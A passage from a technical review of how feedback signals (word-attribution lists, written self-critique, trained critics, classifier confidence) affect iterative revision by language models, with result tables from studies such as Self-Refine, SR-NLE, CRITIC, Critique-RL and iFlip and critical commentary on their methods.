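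The word list can also come from the language model instead of a classifier. In FIZLE, the method from *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), the model names the important words and then changes as few of them as it can. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tried this in *FitCF* with Llama3-8B on AG News, a set of news stories on four topics. For 64.5% of the stories, the model's list included words that weren't in the text.

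They proposed two alternatives. ZeroCF takes the word list from attribution scores for BERT, a small language model they had trained as a classifier. FitCF adds worked examples to the prompt. To make them, it selects a varied set of texts, edits them with ZeroCF, and discards the edits that fail to change BERT's label. It then shows the remaining examples to the generator along with the word list for the new text. The prompts had ten examples for AG News and eight for SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The ranges below cover four attribution methods.

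| Dataset and generator | FIZLE | ZeroCF | FitCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, Llama3-8B | 93.5% | 93.5–98.0% | 94.0–96.0% |
| AG News, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.0% | 51.0–68.0% | 56.0–62.0% |
| AG News, Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% | 16.7–25.0% | 39.0–77.0% |
| SST2, Llama3-8B | 95.5% | 94.0–99.5% | 99.8–100% |
| SST2, Qwen2.5-32B | 86.8% | 70.5–93.0% | 89.0–90.5% |
| SST2, Qwen2.5-72B | 92.0% | 85.0–92.0% | 95.0–96.5% |

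FitCF has a clearly higher label-flip rate than ZeroCF with the largest model, but the results with Qwen2.5-32B are mixed. These rates don't support Wang, Feldhus and colleagues' description of FitCF as consistently better.

It is also hard to tell how much the attribution scores contributed. With Qwen2.5-72B on AG News, leaving the important words identified by attribution out of FitCF lowered the label-flip rate by 2 to 4.5 percentage points for three attribution methods. Halving the number of worked examples lowered it by about 25 points or more. For the fourth method, plain gradients, the rate fell by 35.5 points without the important words, but this method looks like an outlier. Its edits changed almost as many words as the story contained, compared with about a third for the other methods, so its 77% flip rate may come from near-total rewriting.

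Another problem with the measurement is that the generator itself judged whether each edit had changed the label, while the attribution scores came from BERT. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether BERT's word scores help to change BERT's prediction, which is what matters for a loop with a classifier as its evaluator.

### SR-NLE: word lists for revising explanations

CGG, ZeroCF and FitCF put the word list into the prompt for the first and only draft. SR-NLE, the system in Wang and Atanasova's paper, uses it to revise drafts repeatedly. Its drafts are a model's explanations of its own answers, and the revisions are meant to make them more faithful, so that they mention what influenced the answer.

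The model answers a question, explains its answer, and revises the explanation for three rounds without changing the answer. In one version, the feedback is a critique that the model writes anew in each round. In the others, it is a list of the five most important words in the question, which the system computes once and reuses. The list comes from the model's attention weights, integrated gradients, or asking the model to rank the words.

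Wang and Atanasova used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ComVE, where the task is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense; ECQA, which has multiple-choice questions; and e-SNLI, which has the same task as SNLI. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

To measure faithfulness, they used a *counterfactual test*. GPT-4o made 20 versions of each question by inserting an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. "A man walks a dog" might become "A man secretly walks a dog". If the insertion changes the model's answer, the new word must have influenced it, so a faithful explanation should mention the word. Between 2% and 15% of the insertions changed the answer, depending on the model and dataset. The unfaithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the explanation doesn't contain the inserted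 word:

| Feedback | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written critique | 54.81% | 50.64% | 48.57% | 47.58% |
| Words that the model names | 54.81% | 39.01% | 37.47% | 37.23% |
| Words from integrated gradients | 54.81% | 38.80% | 36.84% | 36.30% |
| Words from attention weights | 54.81% | 38.48% | 36.58% | 36.02% |

These are averages over the 12 combinations of model and dataset. All three word lists reduced unfaithfulness much more than the critique did. Sampling 20 explanations and choosing the most typical one, which uses no feedback, gave 49.74% unfaithfulness, only about two points worse than three rounds of critique.

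With attention-based lists, the first round produced 16.3 of the 18.8 points of improvement. That makes sense, because later rounds repeat the same five words. In a few cases, the extra rounds made the results worse. For Mistral on ECQA, with words the model named itself, the rate fell from 47.0% to 40.6% in the first round and then rose to 43.1% by the third.

Much of the advantage of word lists may come from the test. It checks for the exact inserted word, and the revision prompt tells the model to include the listed words in its explanation. If the inserted word is on the list, a model that follows the prompt will pass, even if it doesn't explain what the word had to do with the answer. An explanation that paraphrases "secretly" as "without anyone knowing" fails, and critique-based revisions are presumably more likely to paraphrase.

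Even a random list of words might do well. If a question has 20 words, five random ones will include the inserted word a quarter of the time. A model that worked all five into every explanation would reduce unfaithfulness from 54.8% to about 41%, not far above the results for real attribution scores. Wang and Atanasova do not report a random-word control. Wang and colleagues did test random words with iFlip, on counterfactual edits, and attribution scores had no consistent advantage over them.

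Longer explanations are also more likely to contain any given word. In SR-NLE, explanations grew longer in each round as unfaithfulness fell, and longer word lists, up to nine words, reduced unfaithfulness further. But length can't explain the gap between word lists and written critique, because written critique produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement.

The attribution methods seem to have added little. Lists of words that the model named scored only 1.2 points lower than lists from attention weights. Wang and Atanasova take this as a sign that models can identify the words that matter to their reasoning, but it might also mean that any sensible choice of content words is good enough for this test. In practice, the result is a reason to ask the model, which is simpler and needs no access to its internals.

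### Measuring whether the scores are faithful

Attribution scores can themselves be unfaithful, and a loop that relies on them will then direct the generator to the wrong words. The counterfactual test doesn't apply here, so researchers commonly use three other measures, all based on deleting words. For a text x with predicted label y:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without the top words)

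sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | the top words alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depends on the top words. Sufficiency near zero means those words alone are enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a classifier gives "I didn't like the movie at all" a 92% probability of being negative, and "didn't" is the top word. If the probability falls to 30% without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.62. If the probability is 75% with "didn't" alone, sufficiency is 0.17.

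*Leave-one-out agreement* compares the ranking of words by attribution score with their ranking by how much the prediction changes when each is missing. The usual measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

Deletion leaves fragments unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the broken text may cause part of the change in output. Leave-one-out also underrates words that make the same point. If a review calls a film both "awful" and "dreadful", deleting either word may barely change the output.

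Wang, Feldhus and colleagues report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of attribution scores and the quality of FitCF's edits. On AG News, ranking the attribution methods by sufficiency gave the same order as ranking them by edit quality. But with only four methods, two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in 24, and the researchers checked three measures on two datasets, which made a chance match more likely. The measure that correlated well also differed between datasets. Better scores may well lead to better edits, but these results are weak evidence for that.

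### When the label depends on two sentences

Word lists hurt CGG's performance on SNLI. When Wang and colleagues ran CGG as a baseline for iFlip, a plain prompt with no word list outperformed it on SNLI with all three generators. They suggest that important words often fail to capture the logical relation between premise and hypothesis.

Their faithfulness measurements partly support this. For AttnLRP, comprehensiveness was 0.76–0.79 on film reviews but only 0.07–0.12 on SNLI, so deleting the top words from a sentence pair barely affected the prediction. Sufficiency for AttnLRP was between −0.23 and −0.28 on SNLI, so the classifier was *more* confident with the top words alone than with the full input. By contrast, leave-one-out agreement was higher on SNLI (0.17–0.24) than on film reviews (0.09–0.11). This measure may not be comparable across the two datasets, because the reviews are much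 longer and ranking hundreds of words with tiny individual effects is probably noisy.

A relation between words is hard to express as scores for individual words. CGG's prompt for SNLI includes the premise "Seven people are racing bikes on a sandy track" and the hypothesis "The people are racing". The label is entailment, mainly because "racing" appears in both. If neither occurrence alone adds anything to the classifier's output for entailment, but the two together add 0.8, the Shapley formula gives each a score of 0.4. Each would get the same score if it added 0.4 independently of the other.

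The scores don't show that the label depends on the match between the word in the premise and the word in the hypothesis. Changing "racing" to "riding" in the premise alone would remove the full 0.8, twice what that word's score suggests. Changing both occurrences to "cycling" would replace the two highest-scoring words but leave the label unchanged.

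## Written critique as feedback

A written critique can express a relation that scores for individual words miss, such as the match between "racing" in the premise and "racing" in the hypothesis. But the quality of a critique is limited by its source, which in the simplest systems is the same model that generated the output.

### The Self-Refine procedure

In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues give the same model three prompts:

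1. The *generation prompt* contains the task and a few worked examples. The model writes a first draft.
2. The *feedback prompt* contains the task and the latest draft. Each of its examples shows a task, a draft and a critique of that draft.
3. The *revision prompt* contains the task and every draft and critique so far, in order. Its examples also show the improved draft.

The second and third steps then repeat. The example critiques are *specific* (they identify the phrase or line at fault) and *actionable* (they propose a change). In one example, the draft program adds up the numbers from 1 to N with a loop. The critique is that the loop is slow and the formula N(N+1)/2 would be better, and the revision uses the formula.

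The feedback can also contain a signal to stop revising, such as a high enough score. On tasks with several criteria, a revision can improve the draft on one and make it worse on another, so the model also scores each criterion, and the system uses the scores to choose a draft.

Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks in 2023:

| Task | ChatGPT, first draft | ChatGPT, Self-Refine | GPT-4, first draft | GPT-4, Self-Refine |
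|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 11.4 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Dialogue replies | 40.1 | 59.9 | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 23.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.7 | 63.1 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 27.2 | 37.2 | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a sentence | 44.0 | 67.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.8 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

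The largest gains need careful interpretation. For dialogue, sentiment and acronyms, the figures are the percentage of head-to-head comparisons each version won, so the dialogue figures add up to 100. They show that judges usually preferred the revision, but not how much better it was. GPT-4 was also the judge for the 74.6% figure, so it was evaluating revisions of its own drafts. The results for making code faster and including the given concepts are more reliable because a program can check them.

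Self-Refine's gains don't seem to come from extra attempts alone. When ChatGPT wrote four independent drafts, human judges still preferred the Self-Refine output to all four.

Performance on math problems hardly improved, mostly because the model failed to detect its errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the solutions. The gain rose to 5% or more when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong.

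### Later tests on reasoning problems

Results were similar with newer models. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of Self-Refine on Game of 24, word sorting, checkmate-in-one chess puzzles, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The last two columns give the share of all Game of 24 puzzles whose answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Model | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after | Game of 24, wrong to right | Game of 24, right to wrong |
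|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 11.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 27.6% | 11.2% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 5.1% | 37.8% |

The models could change their answers, but three of the four made them worse on average. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Game of 24 fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini already check their work at length before they answer, which may leave few errors for a separate critique to find. All four models are much less capable than current models.

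### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

A useful critique of a wrong draft has to detect the error, locate it, and explain how to fix it. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so several researchers have tested them separately.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. The tasks were simple, such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swap them, and on the four tasks marked by humans, the annotators agreed almost perfectly. The five language models tested did much worse. GPT-4, the best of them, found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, 52.9% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so at most 14.8% of the time.

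The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake but no written critique. They cut the solution off just before the faulty step, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. As a control, they repeated this from a random step.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
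|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

On most tasks, revision with the true location of the mistake repaired at least about twice as many answers as revision with a random location. Some of the benefit still came from trying again, and most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location. Revision could also make right answers wrong, because a solution with a mistake sometimes still reaches the right answer.

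Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. They estimated that a separate model would have to locate mistakes with 60–70% accuracy for corrections to help more than they hurt on most tasks. For each of five tasks, they trained a small classifier on the other four. This beat prompting PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best score was 37.7%. Two years later, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution, even with a correct solution in the prompt.

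Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested the three abilities separately on 500 of the harder grade-school mathematics problems. Each model first solved the problems. Li then asked it to judge its wrong solutions, repair them unaided, and repair them with a hint about where the error was.

| Model | First-answer accuracy | Errors | Errors detected | Repaired unaided | Repaired with a hint |
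|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

The two weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors than DeepSeek did. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but "deeper" errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic.

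That seems plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval, from 6% to 35%, includes both of the other models' rates. Each model also faced a different set of problems. DeepSeek had already solved all the easier ones, so one would expect a low repair rate on the remaining 30 even if it were the best of the three at correcting any given mistake.

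The detection figures are also less informative than they look because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5's 81.5% may therefore partly reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong, and Claude's 10.1% a tendency to call them correct. Claude could still repair errors it hadn't detected, presumably because the repair prompt led it to work through the problem again.

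Hints raised DeepSeek's repairs from 5 to 8, although Li writes that they hurt all the models. The other two models made far fewer repairs with hints, which looks like the opposite of Tyen and colleagues' result. The difference is that Li's hints came from the model's own attempt to locate the error. A wrong location can direct the model to a sound step instead of the faulty one, so a poor critique may be worse than a bare request to check the work.

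### Critiques from a second model

If a generator is bad at finding its own errors, a different model might do better. *Cross-Refine* (Wang, Anikina et al., 2024) tested this on explanations of answers, using Qwen2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. A second model, the critic, writes feedback on the generator's explanation and an improved version of it. The generator then revises its explanation with both in its prompt.

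The table shows average TIGERScore results. TIGERScore is an automatic measure that subtracts points for each mistake it finds, so scores closer to zero are better. ECQA and e-SNLI are the question sets from the SR-NLE experiments, and HealthFC contains medical claims to check against documents.

| Dataset | Self-Refine | Cross-Refine, same model in both roles | Cross-Refine, two different models |
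|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | −4.91 | −2.20 | −2.88 |
| e-SNLI | −4.44 | −4.03 | −3.58 |
| HealthFC | −1.74 | −1.06 | −2.13 |

Cross-Refine beat Self-Refine on the first two datasets, but the use of a second model doesn't explain all of the improvement. Using one model in both roles worked better than Self-Refine on all three datasets, and better than using two different models on two of them. On the medical claims, pairs of different models did worse than Self-Refine. Wang, Anikina and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models lack the medical knowledge needed to produce good feedback.

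Much of the gain may come from the critic's suggested explanation. With Qwen2 as both critic and generator on e-SNLI, the revision was much closer in meaning to the suggestion (a similarity of 0.85) than to the first draft (0.45), so the generator may largely have copied the suggestion. Removing either the feedback or the suggestion made TIGERScore worse, and Wang, Anikina and colleagues conclude that both parts matter. But BLEURT, another measure, improved in both cases, although they describe it as falling.

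### Critiques that use tools

A tool can give the critique information that neither model has. In 2023, Gou, Shao and colleagues, in *CRITIC*, had the model check its draft with a search engine, a Python interpreter or a toxicity scorer, write a critique that included the result, and revise. They also ran a version in which the model had to supply the evidence itself. These are the results for ChatGPT:

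| Task and measure | First draft | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ questions, F1 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA questions, F1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA questions, F1 | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K mathematics, accuracy | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| SVAMP mathematics, accuracy | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| TabMWP mathematics, accuracy | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
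| Chance of a toxic text in 25 attempts | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. On factual questions, the average gain was 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without it.

On mathematics problems, which the models solved by writing programs, ChatGPT kept most of its improvement without the interpreter. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 2.1 points on GSM8K with the interpreter but lost 1.8 without it, and it lost 3.3 points on SVAMP either way.

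The toxicity result is the most dramatic and the easiest to explain, because the same scorer supplied the feedback and measured the final result. The critique was a sentence such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The result shows that ChatGPT can lower a score it receives, but it isn't independent evidence that the texts became less offensive.

Kamoi and colleagues' objection also applies to search, since the model could have searched before writing its first draft. Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC with ReAct, a system that searches while it answers. With ChatGPT, CRITIC scored an average of 8.2 F1 points higher, so checking a finished draft seems to have some advantage over searching from the start. Their other comparison is weaker because only the revising model could use the search engine. In that comparison, revision with an answer key, which limited corrections to wrong answers,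 scored 3.3 points higher than choosing the best of several fresh answers.

### Trained critics

Prompting relies on a model's existing ability to critique. Researchers have also trained critics directly, usually with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely.

The obvious way to reward a critic is to give it a point if the generator's second answer is correct. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this made critics too conservative. They learned to leave right answers alone but did not get much better at helping to fix wrong ones. Giving 1 point for a repaired answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right made critics aggressive, which put right answers at risk. In both cases, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong drafts and worse at judging the other kind.

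Their solution was to train detection first. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward r_verdict of 1 when its verdict on the draft matches the answer key. In the second stage, the reward is

r = r_revision + 0.2 · r_verdict

where r_revision is 1 if the revised answer is correct, and a penalty discourages the critic from drifting far from the first-stage model. The generator's parameters stay fixed throughout. With Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, the accuracy of the final answers was:

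| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| CTRL, rewarded only for the revision | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% |

MATH, SVAMP and TheoremQA are all sets of mathematics problems. On MATH, the critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the fine-tuned critic. The skill also transferred to the two sets the critic had not trained on, with a large gain on SVAMP (80.3% to 89.7%) and a small one on TheoremQA (19.4% to 21.4%). Xi and colleagues also report that drafting, criticising and revising K times used computation more efficiently than sampling 3K independent answers, which suggests that the benefit of the critiques does not come only from extra attempts.

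This kind of training requires problems with known answers, though the finished critic can work without them. Labels are harder to get when checking an answer takes a lot of resources. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a critic to judge proposals for machine-learning experiments before anyone runs them. Qwen-3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on about 11,000 critiques written by Gemini, and to 66.7% after reinforcement learning on the results of 15,500 proposals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger general model, scored 54.3% with a prompt alone. These figures measure only the accuracy of the critic's judgments, not how much its advice improves the proposals.

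### Vague and wrong criticism

Madaan and colleagues measured how much Self-Refine depends on specific critiques by replacing them with generic ones, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or by removing them.

| Task | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

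Specific feedback helped much more on the sentiment task than on the other two, where it helped only slightly. When the task was to make code faster, revising again without feedback scored within three points of the full method.

Revisions failed more often because the critique was wrong than because the generator mishandled good advice. Among 35 unsuccessful revisions of programs and mathematical solutions that researchers examined, the critique proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The generator mishandled good advice in only 6%, although later experiments with more accurate feedback suggest that this problem can be much larger. A revision can still succeed after a partly wrong critique, as a third of 35 successful revisions did.

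A correct final answer is not enough to identify a good critique, because the generator may have fixed the error without using the critique. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique as training data only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a longer checklist for writing tasks, which have no answer key. The checklist covers whether the critique is specific, actionable and true to the draft, and whether it addresses the most important problems first.

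Other systems reward the critic partly for the quality of the revision. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critiques that lead to revisions judges prefer, and reports improvements in critiques and revisions on five tasks. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, gives no reward for advice that produces no visible improvement, which removes the incentive to use stock phrases.

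### Models that overrate their own text

A generator that criticises its own draft may also be too generous. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this as

bias = (1/n) Σ_i (s_i − t_i)

where s_i is the model's score for its i-th output and t_i is the true score, from a person or an automatic measure. For translation, scores ran from 0 for a perfect text down to −25.

In one example, GPT-4 had to translate a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its first version had "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the phrase had become "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0.

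Human ratings of 50 Yoruba translations per model show the same pattern. Over ten rounds, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, while the translations did not measurably improve.

Part of this growth would probably occur without any favouritism. The loop accepted a revision only when the model's own score for it went up. If those scores contain random errors, the rule will tend to select texts that the model overrates, and repeating it makes the overrating worse. The measure also doesn't compare a model's scores for its own text with its scores for other texts, so a model that overrates every text would look biased towards its own.

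Still, other evidence suggests that it matters whose output a model is checking. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested missed errors in their own output that they could catch when the same errors came from an outside source. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often prompted a correction, so the models seem to have had the ability but not used it. Presenting a draft as someone else's work may therefore be an easy way to improve a feedback prompt.

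Xu, Zhu and colleagues recommend larger models and accurate external feedback, and report that both significantly reduced the bias and led to real improvements. Fewer researchers have tried to remove the bias from the model itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which studies models as judges of open-ended answers, calls its work on response style and training data an initial attempt at this.

### Criticism of good drafts

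Mistaken critiques do more harm when more of the drafts were right to begin with. In an example from Tyen and colleagues' object-tracking task, their method, given the true locations of mistakes, would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%, because there would be few errors to fix and many right answers to lose. Checking more closely for errors can add to the harm. When they asked models about each step separately instead of the whole solution at once, the models located more of the real mistakes but also objected to more of the flawless solutions.

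Pressure from a critic can have the same effect even if the critique contains no argument. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models scientific questions and then responded to the answers with a challenge, a neutral request to check, or approval, regardless of whether the answer was right. On biology questions, Qwen3-max changed 6.98% of its answers from right to wrong, and its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%.

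Their remedy was to train the generator with a reward that depends on both answers:

| First answer | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for the last two rows, although in one of them the generator replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Average accuracy after criticism on three scientific benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Some of that gain may come from a separately trained model that the system uses to settle the final answer. But rewarding only the final answer produced little improvement, which supports using the more detailed reward.

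Wan and colleagues' method, Self-Thought, leaves out criticism of the draft. The model instead describes the task's variables, constraints and problem type, then solves the problem again with this description in its prompt. Self-Thought raised DeepSeek-R1's mean accuracy from 69% to 72%, while Self-Refine lowered it to 61% in the same tests. On Game of 24, Self-Thought turned 11.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers from right to wrong, compared with 37.8% for Self-Refine.

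Weaker models improved much more than stronger ones. GPT-4o-mini rose from 30% to 54% and GPT-4o from 34% to 51%, while o3-mini rose only from 73% to 78%. The small differences for the stronger models are uncertain because two of the five tests are AIME competitions with only 30 problems each.

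## The three signals tested on the same task

The experiments described so far used different models, tasks and measures, so they can't show which signal works best. Wang and colleagues compared all three in iFlip, using the same generators to edit texts for the same classifiers. Written critique had the highest average success rate, narrowly ahead of confidence scores. But for the one generator they also tested without feedback, trying again produced much of the improvement, and a list of random words helped about as much as a confidence score.

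### The experiments

The generator's first prompt contains the original text, its label, the target label and a hint about the task. The generator can revise its output up to five times, so each text gets at most six attempts.

Wang and colleagues used three generators: OLMo2-7B, Qwen3-32B and LLaMA3.3-70B. The final number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The classifiers were versions of BERT trained for each of three datasets: IMDb film reviews, AG News stories on four topics, and SNLI sentence pairs. For SNLI, they tested edits to the premise and the hypothesis separately.

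The feedback was the classifier's confidence, a list of important words, or a critique by the generator. The word lists came from four attribution methods: SHAP, LIME, gradient times input and AttnLRP. Each list contained ten words or a tenth of the words in the text, whichever was larger.

They compared iFlip with five other methods:

- **BAE** uses BERT to replace words with plausible alternatives.
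- **Polyjuice** is a version of GPT-2, a small language model, trained to write counterfactual edits.
- **CGG** puts a list of important words into a single prompt.
- **FIZLE**, in the version used here, simply asks the model to change the label with minimal edits. It leaves out the step in which the model names the important words.
- **Causal What-Ifs**, from Narendra and Chatterjee (2025), has the model reflect on its edit and revise it up to five times. It uses no feedback from the classifier and doesn't stop when an edit succeeds.

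The main measure was the label-flip rate, the share of texts whose predicted label changes:

LFR = (1/N) Σ_i 1[M(x_i) ≠ M(x′_i)]

Here M is the classifier, x_i is an original text, x′_i is its edited version, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise.

*Semantic similarity* measures how much of the original meaning remains. An encoder converts each text into a list of numbers, e(x), and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

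SS = e(x) · e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖)

A similarity of 1 means the encoder maps the two texts to vectors that point in the same direction. Successfully changing a news story's topic also changes its meaning, so some loss of similarity is unavoidable.

*Perplexity* measures fluency by how predictable the edited text is to GPT-2:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)))

where t_1 to t_n are the text's tokens. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity would be 40. Lower is better, though a dull text can score well and an original one badly.

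### Which signal did best

Wang and colleagues report that iFlip's label-flip rate was on average 57.8% higher than the five other methods' rates, and its similarity 8.3% lower. These are relative differences, so they depend partly on how weak the other methods are, and BAE and Polyjuice each changed only about 26% of labels. For the remaining methods, the table gives averages over the three generators, calculated from the published results. The attribution row also averages over the four attribution methods.

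| Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis | Mean flip rate | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 87.8% | 46.7% | 22.5% | 26.9% | 46.0% | 0.82 |
| FIZLE | 73.1% | 29.6% | 38.7% | 48.7% | 47.5% | 0.81 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 88.7% | 49.1% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 56.9% | 0.77 |
| iFlip, attribution | 98.9% | 78.7% | 52.9% | 65.1% | 73.9% | 0.76 |
| iFlip, confidence | 98.5% | 80.0% | 56.9% | 67.7% | 75.8% | 0.76 |
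| iFlip, critique | 98.7% | 78.9% | 60.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 0.79 |

All versions of iFlip had much higher flip rates than the other methods. The version using written critique beat Causal What-Ifs by 21 percentage points and kept slightly more of the original meaning, so its higher flip rate did not come just from making bigger changes. CGG and FIZLE preserved more meaning, but partly because many of their edits were too small to cause a flip. With Qwen3 on AG News, for example, FIZLE had a similarity of 0.86 but a flip rate of 16%.

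iFlip's edits can still be large. One AG News story reports that the mining company Gold Fields has won an appeal in its fight against a hostile takeover. The target label was World. A first attempt mentioned "international concerns" and the United Nations, but the classifier still predicted Business. The next version succeeded by describing a worldwide debate about mining and international stability. The takeover had disappeared from the story.

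Written critique led confidence by only two points, and that lead depended on one generator, Qwen3. On SNLI, Qwen3 scored 59.6% with critique and 46.6% with confidence for premises, and 75.4% and 56.2% for hypotheses. Across the other ten combinations of generator and task, confidence was slightly ahead, 80.6% to 79.8%. OLMo2 did better with confidence overall (80.9% to 78.2%), and LLaMA3.3 did about equally well with both.

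The evidence that critique preserves meaning is more consistent. Critique had the highest similarity of any iFlip signal in 11 of the 12 combinations and tied for the highest in the other. But its edits were often less fluent. When OLMo2 edited SNLI premises, perplexity was 148 with critique and between 54 and 58 with the other signals, though a few garbled outputs could account for that high average.

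Critique also took much longer. These are OLMo2's total running times on the four tasks:

| Feedback | Hours |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 13.0 |
| AttnLRP | 13.2 |
| Gradient times input | 13.5 |
| SHAP | 17.0 |
| LIME | 21.8 |
| Written critique | 35.3 |

Critique took 2.7 times as long as confidence overall and 5.5 times as long on SNLI, where more drafts needed revision. LIME was slow because it runs the classifier on many altered copies of each text. For OLMo2, confidence was faster and more successful than critique.

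### Revising with no feedback or random words

Wang and colleagues tested whether the content of the feedback mattered by running OLMo2 with no feedback, with randomly chosen words, and with the words that the attribution methods ranked *least* important. The rows for the most and least important words show averages across the four attribution methods.

| Feedback | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis | Mean |
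|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Least important words | 97.2% | 75.7% | 58.1% | 76.5% | 76.9% |
| Most important words | 97.3% | 76.8% | 59.1% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% | 80.9% |

With OLMo2, FIZLE's single plain prompt changed 40.1% of labels. The loop without feedback changed 74.8%, and confidence scores added only six more points. Most of the improvement over a plain prompt therefore didn't require any information about what was wrong with the draft.

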